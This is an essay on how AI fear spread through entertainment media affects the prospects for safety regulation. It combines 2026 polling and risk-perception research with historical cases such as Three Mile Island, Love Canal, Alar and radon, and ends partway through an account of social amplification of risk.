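# How the spread of AI fear on media platforms affects the chances of safety regulation

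## How public fear reaches lawmakers: the basic concepts

People fear different things about artificial intelligence (AI). Some fear catastrophic AI risk, which is the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, an irreversible loss of human control or human extinction. Others fear present AI harms, which are already occurring and include sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images that AI makes of real people), chatbots that harm children, bias, fraud and job loss. Safety regulation is the laws and orders governments use to try to reduce these risks and harms. Polling on AI provides little evidence that frightened voters demand such regulation, though one would expect them to in a democracy.

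Between 29 May and 3 June 2026 The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered US voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters expected extinction but left AI out of their top two, so by subtraction only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI that highly. This means that about 7% of those who expected extinction treated AI as a leading issue, compared with 6% of all voters. The figures are rounded, the overlapping group is small (some 60 respondents), and some people probably agree with an alarming statement because doing so has no consequences for them. Even so, expecting extinction seems to have had very little to do with caring about AI as a political issue.

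### Concern and salience

Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about a risk. Salience is how high they rank an issue against others, for instance when deciding how to vote. Someone can be very concerned about twenty issues, but only a few of them can rank near the top.

Concern about AI is high, but the issue is less salient to voters than the economy. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 38% of American adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A month later, Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as voters' leading priorities. EconoTimes'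 *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) described a survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

Polls that list issues may even overstate public concern about AI, because the list reminds respondents of it. In June, pollsters for Napolitan News Service's *Survey Of 2,000 Registered Voters* (2026) asked people to name the most important political issue in a few words of their own. The economy got 32% and Iran 10%. Climate was the smallest named category, at 1%, and AI had no category. AI also ranks below other issues outside the United States. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) drew on surveys of about 2,000 people in each of the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland, where the public ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

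Legislators have reason to attend to salience first. A senator who votes against a rule that 86% of the public favours loses few votes if almost nobody chooses a candidate based on that issue. Trippenbach and colleagues, citing earlier research, note that elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome when the public ranks an issue low. They have a stake in this claim, since they argue for campaigns to raise the salience of AI and two of the four, Trippenbach and Scala, work for the Seismic Foundation. However, the claim is fairly common in political science.

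Salience can also change quickly, so a single poll is a poor forecast. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls showed that ending *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights, was unpopular, but they did not show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the ruling was overturned. Polls may likewise understate the political effect of a danger that voters still regard as theoretical.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

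In the 1970s, the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein studied why some hazards frighten people far more than their death toll would predict. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked experts and three groups of lay people (members of the League of Women Voters, students and members of a civic club) to rate the risk of thirty activities and technologies. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the experts ranked it much lower and rated surgery, swimming and X-rays as riskier than the lay groups did.

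The researchers then compared the scores with the best estimates of annual deaths they could find, which covered 25 of the 30 items. The experts' scores matched the death estimates so closely that "risk" seems to have meant little more to them than annual deaths. Lay scores matched the estimates only moderately, partly because of how people imagined a bad year. More than a quarter of respondents expected nuclear power to cause at least 100,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous. The official Reactor Safety Study estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later cancers, and had about a one in two million chance of happening in a given year.

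The rest had to do with the character of the hazard. All the groups rated each item on nine qualities, including whether people face the risk voluntarily, whether they can control it and whether the harm is delayed. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of the scale on all nine. Many of the ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce the nine qualities to two dimensions, which Slovic's later work calls dread and unknown risk. Dread covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal. Unknown risk, or unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, delayed in their effects or poorly understood by science.

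Catastrophic AI risk is at the far end of both the dread and unfamiliarity scales. It would be fatal and involuntary, it could strike everyone at once, and nobody has seen it happen. Chatbot harm to children also ranks high on dread, because a child may die, but it is less unfamiliar because there are known victims and parents already know about teenage suicide. Job loss is less dreaded and even more familiar, since earlier machines also put people out of work. These placements are judgments based on the definitions, not survey scores, and a parent of teenagers might well rank chatbot harm highest.

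Extinction appears to move people less than other AI issues, although its dread and unfamiliarity would suggest the opposite. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise people, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Researchers at the University of Zurich likewise found that people worried more about immediate AI risks than about a threat to humanity. One explanation Trippenbach and colleagues give is that people engage with information they can connect to their own lives, which they can't do with an AI takeover. If so, unfamiliarity makes a hazard more frightening when a pollster brings it up, but also easier to forget afterwards. A message test measures what people say they would do, which is weaker evidence than petitions or votes, but the result agrees with the gap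 in The Argument's poll.

The more useful people find a technology, the safer they also tend to think it is. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which applies the same psychometric method to AI, notes this pattern in nuclear energy, gene technology and other fields. Somebody who relies on a chatbot at work may therefore discount warnings about it, whether or not they are sound.

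### How a problem reaches the policy agenda

The policy agenda is the short list of problems that lawmakers are seriously working on at a given time. Committees have few hearing days and staff have few hours, so a problem that gets on the list usually displaces another. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026), a review for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, treats this scarcity as the starting point for the whole field.

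The most common account of who gets through to lawmakers comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who in 1984 described three separate streams: problems that people want the government to solve, policies that experts have worked out, and politics, which includes elections, interest groups and the public mood. Major change becomes possible when all three meet in a policy window, a brief period in which lawmakers are paying attention, have a workable proposal and have a motive to adopt it. Most windows close without action. The framework is meant for ambiguous situations. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that ambiguity means there is more than one way of thinking about the same problem. AI is an obvious candidate because one senator may see a threat to jobs where another sees a threat to children or a race with China.

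A focusing event, a sudden and visible event that pushes a problem onto the agenda, often opens the policy window. Kingdon used the term loosely, counting powerful symbols and even a policymaker's personal experiences as well as disasters. Birkland (2018) thinks this is too broad and would reserve the term for sudden, unpredictable events. The dispute matters for AI because there has been no catastrophe to point to. A film or a viral post could count as a focusing event under Kingdon's definition, but under Birkland's it could at most substitute for one.

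Real disasters do not always lead to much policy change either. In *After Disaster*, Birkland contrasts the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over cleanup law, with the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, which led to less change because its effects were intangible and the politics of nuclear power was already polarised. According to Signé, Birkland's research suggests that an event's influence also depends on how interested the public already is in the subject, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. A model's misbehaviour in a laboratory test is harder for the public to grasp than an oiled seabird on television, because it has to be explained first.

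Public interest then fades. In a 1972 essay on environmental politics, the economist Anthony Downs described an issue-attention cycle in five stages. First, a problem exists but only specialists notice it. Second, the public discovers it with alarm and has great confidence that something can be done. Third, people realise what a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Fourth, interest declines, partly from discouragement and partly from boredom. Fifth, the issue gets only occasional attention for a long time, though agencies and programmes from the alarmed period may carry on working. Downs's main claim, that people see the cost just as their attention runs out, remains a useful warning to anyone drafting a bill, although critics find five stages too many and say he ignored how one issue can keep another alive. Social media may speed up the cycle, since research in Signé's review links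 these platforms to faster waves of attention and shorter attention spans.

The political scientist Daniel Schiff found direct evidence that online attention to AI reaches Congress. In his 2024 study, which Signé summarises, public attention to AI on social media led lawmakers' attention to it, but only for the economic side of AI. The effect disappeared for the ethical side, even though lawmakers were themselves talking more about ethics. Lawmakers seem to pick up the public signals that suit their existing priorities.

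### Room for regulation

Getting attention is only part of making a law. Room for regulation means the range of rules that could be proposed, passed and kept in force at a given time, and four questions help to measure it:

1. Did the issue get onto the agenda?
2. Could a majority form?
3. Did the rule fit the risk?
4. Did the rule last?

Hearings, bills with serious sponsors and time for debate show that an issue is on the agenda. Winning enough votes to pass a law is harder. In the US Congress, a bill normally needs a majority in both chambers, sixty votes in the Senate to end debate, and the president's signature. Those votes are harder to find when one party's voters are much more concerned than the other's, and such a gap has begun to appear on AI. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a September poll, 53% of Democrats called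 the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans.

A rule fits the risk when it acts on what causes the harm and costs no more than the harm justifies. Such a rule is harder to write in a hurry. Cairney (2017) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that by the time attention suddenly turns to a problem, it is too late to design a new solution, so lawmakers use one that somebody has already prepared, perhaps for a different problem. A rule lasts if it survives repeal attempts, court challenges, budget cuts and preemption, in which a federal law or order overrides state laws on the same subject.

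Public fear can put AI safety on the legislative agenda but damage the later stages of making and enforcing a law. Suppose a clip of a household robot attacking its owner reaches 60 million people in a week. A Senate committee that had no plans to discuss robots holds a hearing within the month. One party's leaders then use the clip to accuse the other of selling out to industry, and several members who might have sponsored a bill together decide not to. A measure narrowly passes as part of a spending bill. Its text comes from the only available draft, an old proposal on toy safety, so it requires an off switch on home robots but does not cover the software that runs warehouses and power grids, where a fault could kill many more people. In the spring, a journalist shows that the owner staged the attack. The sponsors stop mentioning the law, the agency in charge loses its enforcement budget,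 and opponents cite the hoax whenever anyone proposes another AI bill.

### What counts as an entertainment platform

The clip in that example could have spread on any of several entertainment platforms, which here means services or outlets that make money by holding an audience's attention. On these platforms, a warning about AI has to compete with jokes, sport and gossip. Video feeds such as TikTok and YouTube are the clearest examples. Downs described the underlying problem in 1972, when he wrote that much of the public consumes news as entertainment, so an issue has to stay dramatic to keep its place in the news.

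X, formerly Twitter, belongs in the group although much of it is text and many of its users are there for politics. Like the video services, it uses engagement ranking, which orders a feed by predicted clicks, watch time, replies or shares. Its readers also include an unusual number of journalists, legislative staff and AI researchers, so a popular post needs fewer steps to reach a senator's office. A podcast guest may get three hours to explain an argument, but the host still needs listeners, and many more people will see a one-minute excerpt in a video feed than will hear the whole conversation. Celebrity news selects by fame, so an actor's opinion on human extinction gets coverage that an engineer's would not. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) describes how people, media and institutions make a hazard's social effects larger than its direct harm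 would suggest, and all of these media can take part in that process.

The category excludes scientific journals, wire services and committee hearings, but material from them can easily become part of it. A hearing, for example, becomes entertainment when someone posts a short clip of its angriest part.

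## Film, television and the regulation of nuclear power, toxic waste and pesticides, 1979–2001

Before social media, cinema and network television carried fear of technology to the largest audiences. Judging by the dates and numbers, the policies on reactors, waste dumps and pesticides that many people attribute to a film or broadcast were often already under way, had other causes or were never adopted.

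### Three Mile Island and *The China Syndrome*

Nuclear power in the 1970s was very safe by official estimates. According to *Placing Risk Between Panic and Apathy* (Russell, 1988), the Reactor Safety Study put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at 1 in 5 billion, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car crash. The study's estimate left out delayed deaths. The industry hurt itself by telling the public that an accident was impossible.

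The thriller *The China Syndrome*, which opened on 16 March 1979, is about a television reporter who discovers that a power company is hiding safety faults at its reactor. Twelve days after it opened, a cooling failure made worse by operator error partly melted the core of Unit 2 at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, an industry account, the accident injured nobody and exposed nobody to harmful radiation. The journalist Russell judged it more of a public relations disaster than a health problem. The film and the accident came so close together that polls can't separate their effects, but the film gave people a story about managers who lie, and the confused official statements in the days after the accident seemed to fit it.

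The American nuclear industry was already in decline before the Three Mile Island accident, which is usually blamed for its collapse. Utilities cancelled more than 120 reactor orders, by the count in Visualizing Energy's *Watch the History of Nuclear Power in the U.S.*, but Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all US cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. The last construction start before a 36-year gap was in 1977. Reactors had become expensive, many took more than a decade to build, and demand for electricity had softened after the energy price shocks. Some building continued after 1979, and the yearly record in Koomey's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause of US nuclear power's woes?* shows completions slowing around 1980 and picking up again in the mid-1980s.

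The other 60% of cancellations are harder to attribute to a cause. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission imposed new requirements on control rooms, operator training and emergency planning. In *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart*, the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, blames the new rules for soaring costs at half-built plants and for the end of new construction for most of three decades. If that is right, fear led to some cancellations by raising costs, and a list that gives "cost" and "public opinion" as separate causes understates its effect. But utilities were already cancelling reactors in large numbers before the rules existed. The accident probably ended some projects that could have survived and hastened the end of many that could not.

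After the Three Mile Island accident, reactor safety went straight to the top of the policy agenda. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had the power to write rules, so Congress did not need to pass a law. The rules on training and control rooms suited the hazard, because the operators had misread their instruments. The wider retreat from nuclear power was a poor response wherever coal replaced it, since air pollution from coal kills far more people per unit of electricity. Most of the rules lasted, although the fear weakened. Physics Today notes that the undamaged Unit 1 restarted in 1985 and ran until 2019. In 2024 its owner announced plans to reopen it.

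### Love Canal and Superfund

Love Canal was a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls, New York, built around a trench where a chemical company had buried some 20,000 tons of waste. City and state officials studied it in 1977. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, they found contamination affecting 57% of the homes at the canal's southern end, and a "moderate excess" of miscarriages and underweight babies on the street beside it. The number of families was small, and nobody could say which illnesses the chemicals had caused.

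In August 1978 the state closed the local school and moved out about 240 families. It bought more than 200 homes for almost $7 million. At least 700 other families did not qualify, even though tests had found toxic substances in their homes too, according to the Levin Center's *Portrait in Oversight: Love Canal* (2022). These families had good reason to keep the story on television. Retro Report's *Toxic Waste in the Neighborhood* includes footage from the ABC documentary *The Killing Ground* in which a resident describes losing a baby before birth and lists the sick children next door. Protesters burned effigies of President Carter, his wife and his daughter.

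In the spring of 1980, somebody leaked a preliminary study by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which suggested that residents might have damaged chromosomes. The agency had not yet confirmed the result, and outside scientists soon criticised the study for lacking a proper control group, but their criticism had little effect. Carter declared a second emergency, and the government offered to move the remaining families. Scholars later made Love Canal a standard example of an availability cascade, in which people believe a claim because they keep hearing it, then repeat it to others.

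On 11 December 1980, Congress passed the Superfund law, which taxed the oil and chemical industries to pay for cleaning up abandoned dumps and made polluters liable for the cost. The EPA's own history calls public perception of the dangers at Love Canal a "catalyst" for the law. In this case, both the issue's place on the agenda and the majority for the law clearly followed public fear. The law lasted. In 1986, after a gas leak at Bhopal in India had killed thousands of people, Congress strengthened it and added a right for communities to know about local chemicals.

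Superfund's spending was poorly matched to the risk. The EPA's *Unfinished Business* (1987), a staff comparison of 31 environmental problems, ranked abandoned waste sites eighth for cancer risk, with just over 1,000 cases a year nationwide. Even that estimate was uncertain, because the staff had extrapolated from 35 sites to about 25,000. *Environmental Protection* (1991), a report by the GAO, the auditing office of Congress, projected that the yearly cost of Superfund and related work would rise from $683 million in 1987 to over $8 billion by 2000. But counting cancers isn't the only way to judge the law. Families next to a leaking dump faced a high risk that they had not chosen and often couldn't afford to move away from, and making the polluter pay addressed that directly.

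### *The Day After*

Brandon Stoddard, an executive at the ABC network, had the idea for *The Day After*, a film about nuclear war, after watching *The China Syndrome*, according to the film's page on Kris Yotam's wiki. Experts could measure waste and radiation, but nobody had a sound way to estimate the probability of a nuclear war. Few doubted that one would kill many millions of people. The film, which set the attack in Kansas, drew about 100 million viewers on 20 November 1983. It reached 46% of all homes with a television and 62% of homes watching television at the time, according to *'Remember! It's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012).

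Psychologists and pollsters measured attitudes before and after *The Day After* was broadcast. *Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) reports a nationwide survey on defence spending, a freeze on nuclear weapons, disarmament, the likelihood and severity of war, and whether people felt they could do anything about it politically. Most of these before-and-after studies found no clear shift in attitudes, but there were exceptions. For *Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989), researchers visited households two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, asking about the salience of nuclear war as well as opinions on policy. They concluded that the polls had given a misleading impression. In a separate study of students, viewers felt more negative about nuclear weapons after seeing the film, while students who hadn't seen it became somewhat more favourable to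 nuclear warfare.

A small average effect is not very surprising. Americans had argued about the arms race for years by late 1983, and the film could do little to change the opinion of a viewer who already thought nuclear war would be terrible. Viewers could also draw opposite lessons from its horrors, seeing a reason to disarm if they believed that weapons cause wars, or to rearm if they believed that weapons prevent them.

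President Reagan watched the film at Camp David a month before the broadcast, against his chief of staff's objections. Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, quotes the diary entry in which Reagan called it "very effective" and wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed", and argues that the film helped to turn him towards arms control. Mental Floss prints a longer version of the entry, which weakens that argument. In it, Reagan concluded that the country must do all it could "to have a deterrent and to see there is never a nuclear war", and deterrence was already his policy. He did soften his language towards Moscow in early 1984, and in 1987 he signed a treaty abolishing a class of missiles. But a NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed the Soviet leadership, Pentagon officials had briefed him on the real war plans that autumn, and Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. The film may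 have contributed, but a diary entry and a sequence of dates can't establish how much.

No law followed the broadcast. Nuclear weapons were already on the agenda, as the House of Representatives had passed a freeze resolution that May, and the film did not produce a majority for anything new. There is therefore hardly any rule to judge for how well it fitted the risk or how long it lasted, unless one credits the film with the 1987 treaty, which survived until 2019. Advertisers did not yet want to buy access to a huge, frightened audience. Reagan wrote in his diary a month before the broadcast that ABC had not sold any of the film's 25 advertising slots, and that he could "see why".

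### Alar

Growers sprayed apples with Alar, the trade name of daminozide, to keep them crisp. It breaks down partly into a chemical called UDMH, which caused tumours in laboratory animals. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, estimated that about 250 of every million children exposed would eventually get cancer. The EPA estimated 45 per million. HuffPost's *The True Alar Story III*, which defends the NRDC, attributes part of the gap to the EPA's practice of treating everyone as an adult, although small children eat much more apple for their weight. The two sides also used different surveys of what people ate.

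On 26 February 1989 the CBS news programme *60 Minutes* broadcast the NRDC's findings, and the actress Meryl Streep joined the group's campaign. Schools took apples off the menu and parents poured juice down the drain. Education Week (1989) reported that three federal agencies issued a joint statement in March saying that there was no "imminent hazard" and that schools should go on serving apples. The EPA and the industry thought that growers treated 5% of apples or fewer. Between February and June the price of a box of Red Delicious fell from $15.46 to $8.29, according to ABC7 New York's *Chemicals coat apples decades after Alar scare*. That is a drop of 46%, but the price of one variety over four months can't show how much of the drop the broadcast caused.

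The manufacturer, Uniroyal, withdrew Alar from the US market that year, and in November the EPA ended its use on food. It is unclear whether the broadcast caused this. *An Unhappy Anniversary*, by the American Council on Science and Health, a group that considers the scare baseless, dates the EPA's phase-out order to 1 February, more than three weeks before the programme. The phase-out was due to finish by July 1990. If that date for the order is right, the fear ended Alar's use on food some months sooner and made Uniroyal stop fighting the phase-out, but it did not change the outcome.

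People still disagree about whether Alar was a false alarm. The council's best argument is that the animal tests used excessive doses. Researchers gave mice UDMH at four to eight times the maximum tolerated dose, which was at least 133,000 times the highest estimate of what a preschool child consumed. 80% of the males died early from poisoning rather than cancer, and the agency conceded that such doses made the study questionable. The Los Angeles Times (1994) added that an international panel considered the residues safe, and that Californian and British reviewers found the cancer risk minuscule.

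The EPA reviewed the evidence again and in 1992 still found that Alar on food posed an unreasonable cancer risk. In a 1995 statement reprinted in PBS's *The Alar "Scare" Was for Real*, the agency dismissed as "nonsense" the claim that only huge exposures were dangerous. Apple growers sued the NRDC and CBS and lost. In a passage quoted by HuffPost, the appeals court held that the growers had offered no affirmative evidence that Alar was harmless to children. The ruling is weaker scientific evidence than the NRDC's supporters take it to be, because the growers' failure to prove the broadcast false does not show that it was true.

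Both camps tend to confuse whether the EPA should have banned Alar with whether parents should have thrown out the juice. The ban was reasonable, because even the agency's own low estimate of the risk, 45 per million, was far above the one in a million it usually treated as negligible, and apples can be grown without Alar. The panic was unreasonable, because the risk builds up over years and a few more weeks of apples would have made almost no difference. Alar was on the agenda before the fear spread, and banning it didn't require a vote in Congress. The ban was proportionate to a small risk, had a modest lasting cost, and remains in force. The broadcast may have mattered more for what came later. A co-chair of the NRDC's campaign told ABC7 New York that its real achievement was the change in pesticide standards, which regulators had based on a healthy young man and later tightened to protect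 children.

### BSE and genetically modified crops in Europe

BSE, or mad cow disease, spread through British herds because farmers fed cattle the processed remains of other cattle. A royal commission had warned in 1979 that this practice could recycle disease and had recommended minimum processing standards. The Labour government lost an election before it could act, and its Conservative successor did not follow the advice, according to the European Environment Agency. Ministers then spent a decade assuring the public that beef was safe, and in 1990 the agriculture minister offered his young daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

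On 20 March 1996 the British government announced that BSE had probably passed to humans and called the evidence a "cause for great concern". Within days newspapers were asking whether anybody could still trust ministers, and the European Union banned exports of British beef. The European Environment Agency cites cost estimates of up to £15 billion, including the effects on jobs. Fewer than 200 people in Britain have died of the human form of the disease, but in 1996 experts could not rule out a far larger number. BSE reached the political agenda years late, but majorities for action then formed quickly, and strict bans on feeding animal remains to cattle addressed the cause and lasted. The delay was a case of attenuation, where a serious hazard draws little concern or action, and it made the later amplification worse.

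Genetically modified (GM) crops arrived in the same year. British shoppers liked them at first, and a GM tomato paste outsold the ordinary product by two to one. Experts considered the hazard slight because nobody had traced an illness to an approved GM food, though ecologists still had questions about the effects on other plants and insects. Public opinion turned against GM food within two years. In August 1998 the scientist Árpád Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed his rats, a claim the Royal Society later rejected. The UK Parliament's study of press coverage in the first half of 1999 counted articles each week and tracked how often they mentioned BSE.

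Similar controversies broke out almost simultaneously in several countries. Seifert (2006) argues in *Synchronised national publics as functional equivalent of an integrated European public* that they pushed national governments into opposing the technology and led to much tighter EU rules. The EU approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004. *More than a Food Fight*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported in 2001 that the European Parliament had opened the way to ending this unofficial moratorium, but the moratorium lasted another three years. The same article reported that over half of American soybeans and more than 70% of American cotton came from GM seed.

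BSE helps explain this contrast, because it had taught Europeans that official reassurance about food could be false. Campaigners, supermarkets and farm politics also differed. A cautious European temperament is a weaker explanation, because in earlier decades the contrast ran the other way. *The Regulation of GMOs in Europe and the United States* cites research from the 1980s in which Americans trusted officials less than Europeans did and were more sceptical of new technologies. Fear put GM crops on the political agenda and produced majorities for rules that have proved very durable. The rules fitted the evidence on food safety poorly, but they suited a public that wanted labels and a choice, which is reasonable even when the food is safe.

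### Radon

Radon is a colourless, odourless radioactive gas that rises from uranium in the ground and collects in houses. In 1987 EPA staff attributed 5,000 to 20,000 lung cancers a year to it, some caused jointly with smoking, and the EPA now estimates that it causes 21,000 deaths a year. By these estimates, radon was by far the deadliest of the hazards that Americans faced in these cases, but it has never caused a public panic.

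*Public Response to the Risk from Geological Radon* (Sandman, Weinstein and Klotz, 1987) drew on questionnaires from 141 New Jersey residents and a statewide survey of 800. It found that apathy was the most common response to radon, though state officials had expected a stronger reaction. At about the same time, people in the state threatened civil disobedience over a plan to dilute soil from an old luminous-paint factory and dump it in a quarry near Vernon. The protesters won, although state experts thought the soil gave off insignificant levels of radon. Sandman explained the difference to Russell by saying that the gas in people's basements "has no villain", whereas the soil came from a company and the government was imposing it on a town.

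Congress still passed the Indoor Radon Abatement Act of 1988, which set the goal of making indoor air as free of radon as the air outside. The EPA has pursued it through a voluntary programme of advice, testing and grants, and one of its television advertisements won a national Emmy award in 2001. But only about 469,000, or 7%, of the 6.7 million detached houses built between 2001 and 2005 had radon-resistant features, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *More Action Needed to Protect Public from Indoor Radon Risks* (2008). Under 3% of the 76.1 million existing houses had any. Total exposure to radon was still growing, and the agency told its inspectors that it didn't think the goal was achievable.

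Radon got onto the agenda, and legislation on it won a majority, without public fear. The law has lasted, but it does little about the cause of the problem. Apathy is not the only reason. Governments are reluctant to regulate private homes, where the gas is found, and sellers and builders would bear the costs. But public pressure might have overcome these obstacles, for instance by getting more states to require radon tests when a house is sold.

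### Inferences from chosen cases

| Case | Hazard as experts saw it | Effect on agenda | Majority for action | Fit with the risk | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Little radiation released | Immediate | Not needed; agency rules | Good for training, poor where coal replaced reactors | Yes |
| Love Canal, 1978–80 | Severe locally, modest nationally | Strong | Yes | Partial; high cost per cancer avoided | Yes, and strengthened |
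| *The Day After*, 1983 | Enormous harm, unknown probability | Already on it | None formed | No rule followed | No rule followed |
| Alar, 1989 | Small; disputed | Already on it | Not needed; agency action | Reasonable | Yes |
| BSE, 1996 | Uncertain, possibly very large | Late, then immediate | Yes | Good | Yes |
| GM crops, 1996–2001 | Slight for food, open for ecology | Strong | Yes | Poor on food safety | Yes |
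| Radon, 1988 | Thousands of deaths a year | Some, without public fear | Yes | Poor; voluntary | Yes, with little effect |

People remember most of these cases because something dramatic followed, so the cases can't show how often fear leads to law. Historians have little reason to write about a broadcast that frightened viewers for a week and changed nothing. The "yes" answers in the right-hand column also don't show that laws prompted by fear usually last, because a law that Congress repealed in its second year would probably not be on the list.

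Selected cases can still refute a general claim, since one counterexample is enough. Radon is a counterexample to the idea that legislators act on a hazard only when the public is afraid of it, and *The Day After* to the idea that a vast audience for a frightening film is enough to produce a law. Reliable dates can also rule out a cause that came after its supposed effect, as they do for the large share of reactors that were cancelled early. Comparing two reactions to the same substance, as in New Jersey, holds constant many factors that differ between hazards such as nuclear war and pesticides on apples. But estimating how far fear distorts regulation in general requires a list of hazards that were not chosen for their drama.

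### *Unfinished Business*

The EPA compiled such a list in 1986 and 1987. Its head, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 career managers and experts to compare all the problems the agency might deal with, which they divided into 31 areas. Over about nine months, four groups ranked the problems by cancer risk, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems, and "welfare" effects such as spoiled materials and poor visibility. They did not combine the four rankings. They also did not consider how much it would cost to reduce each risk or whether people had chosen to take it.

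The groups found less data than they had hoped for, as their director explains in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency* (Morgenstern, 1987), and filled the gaps with judgment. In the cancer ranking, for example, radon tied for first place with workers' exposure to chemicals, although the staff could count only about 250 cases a year from that exposure. The count covered just four substances, while workers potentially encountered more than 20,000. Pesticide residues on food ranked third, with an estimate of 6,000 cases extrapolated from seven chemicals.

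In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), task force member Frederick Allen then compared the results with Roper Organization polls from 1984 to 1986. The table combines his comparison with Morgenstern's account of where the agency was putting its effort.

| Problem | Staff ranking of risk | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium to low | High | High |
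| Chemical plant accidents | Accounts differ | High | Low |
| Pesticides | High | Medium | Low |
| Workers' exposure to chemicals | High for health | Medium | Low |
| Indoor air pollution, including radon | High for health | Low | Low |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health | Low | Low |
| Global warming | High for ecosystems | Low | Low |

Morgenstern concluded that, overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the staff's estimates of risk. Chemical accidents were an exception, because they frightened people but got little effort from the agency. Morgenstern lists them among the neglected high risks, while Allen lists them as medium or low. These rows also come from the areas where the rankings diverged most, but both the staff and the public considered some other problems serious, such as outdoor air pollution.

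Leslie Roberts reported in Science in 1990 that the agency had spent several billion dollars on cleaning up waste in 1987, but only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change. The waste spending reflected public concern, though mostly not about people's own surroundings. In Roper's polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was near enough to threaten their own health. Allen attributed the low concern about global warming to its distant, hard-to-imagine consequences, the lack of a single culprit, and unfamiliarity. These explanations apply about as well to catastrophic AI risk.

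This is the best early evidence of crowding out in regulation, meaning a loss of attention to one risk because of attention to another, but part of it is indirect. The staff compared levels of effort but did not test whether radon would have received more if waste had received less, as crowding out requires. Superfund had its own taxes, which Congress would not necessarily have raised for anything else. But the hazards did share the time of managers, scientists and congressional committees. According to GAO, the agency's operating budget, which excludes Superfund, fell from $1.7 billion in 1979 to $1.0 billion in 1983 and did not recover in real terms until 1991, while Congress kept adding duties with deadlines. Under those conditions, the agency was likely to put off problems that no law required it to address and that the public was not angry about.

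Two other objections are weaker than they appear. One is that a risk may rank low because the agency has already spent heavily on controlling it. Morgenstern accepts this for industrial water pollution, but notes that the risks from waste sites appeared low even without a long history of spending. The other is that the staff were guessing. In 1989 a new EPA administrator, William Reilly, asked the agency's Science Advisory Board to check their work. The board's outside experts criticized the data and the categories and declined to rank the health risks, but *Reducing Risk* (1990), their report, came to much the same view of the mismatch.

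A third, more fundamental objection is that the public and the experts were answering different questions, as Allen pointed out. People also care whether a risk is imposed on them, whether it is fair and whether somebody is to blame, and an agency in a democracy may properly consider these concerns. They would justify spending more per life saved on Love Canal than on radon, though it is hard to see how they would justify spending about a thousand times more.

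Reilly wanted to move money towards the larger risks but mostly couldn't. His aides told Roberts that existing laws, salaries and rent fixed about 80% of the budget, and that Congress had made its wishes plain about most of the rest, leaving about 5% that they could freely redirect. Congress had written the public's fears of the late 1970s into statutes, and the agency still had to follow them after its staff had ranked other dangers higher.

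## The theory of social amplification of risk and its critics, 1987–2022

The EPA's 1987 comparison showed that public concern and estimated risk often diverged, but it did not explain why one hazard alarmed people and another did not. Researchers at Clark University in Massachusetts were studying that question at the same time because of nuclear waste. In 1987 Kasperson, Emel and colleagues, in *Radioactive Wastes and the Social Amplification of Risk*, considered why plans for waste sites caused so much concern when the apparent risks were small. Their example was site characterisation, the drilling and testing that engineers do before anyone decides to build a permanent store. There is normally no waste on the site at that stage, so physical danger can't account for much of the alarm.

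Kasperson, the psychologist Paul Slovic and their colleagues turned the idea into a general framework in 1988. Nevada's Nuclear Waste Project Office partly funded their work while the state was fighting a federal plan to bury the country's nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain. This does not make the theory wrong, but Nevada had a stake in how people saw the risk and an obvious use for a theory that counts lost business and public distrust among the harms of a waste site.

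### From event to ripple effects

Engineers commonly measure a risk by multiplying the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people therefore count as equal risks, with one expected death each. Kasperson and colleagues objected that this measure leaves out much of the damage an accident does to society. The accident at Three Mile Island, for example, released little radiation but devastated the company that owned the plant.

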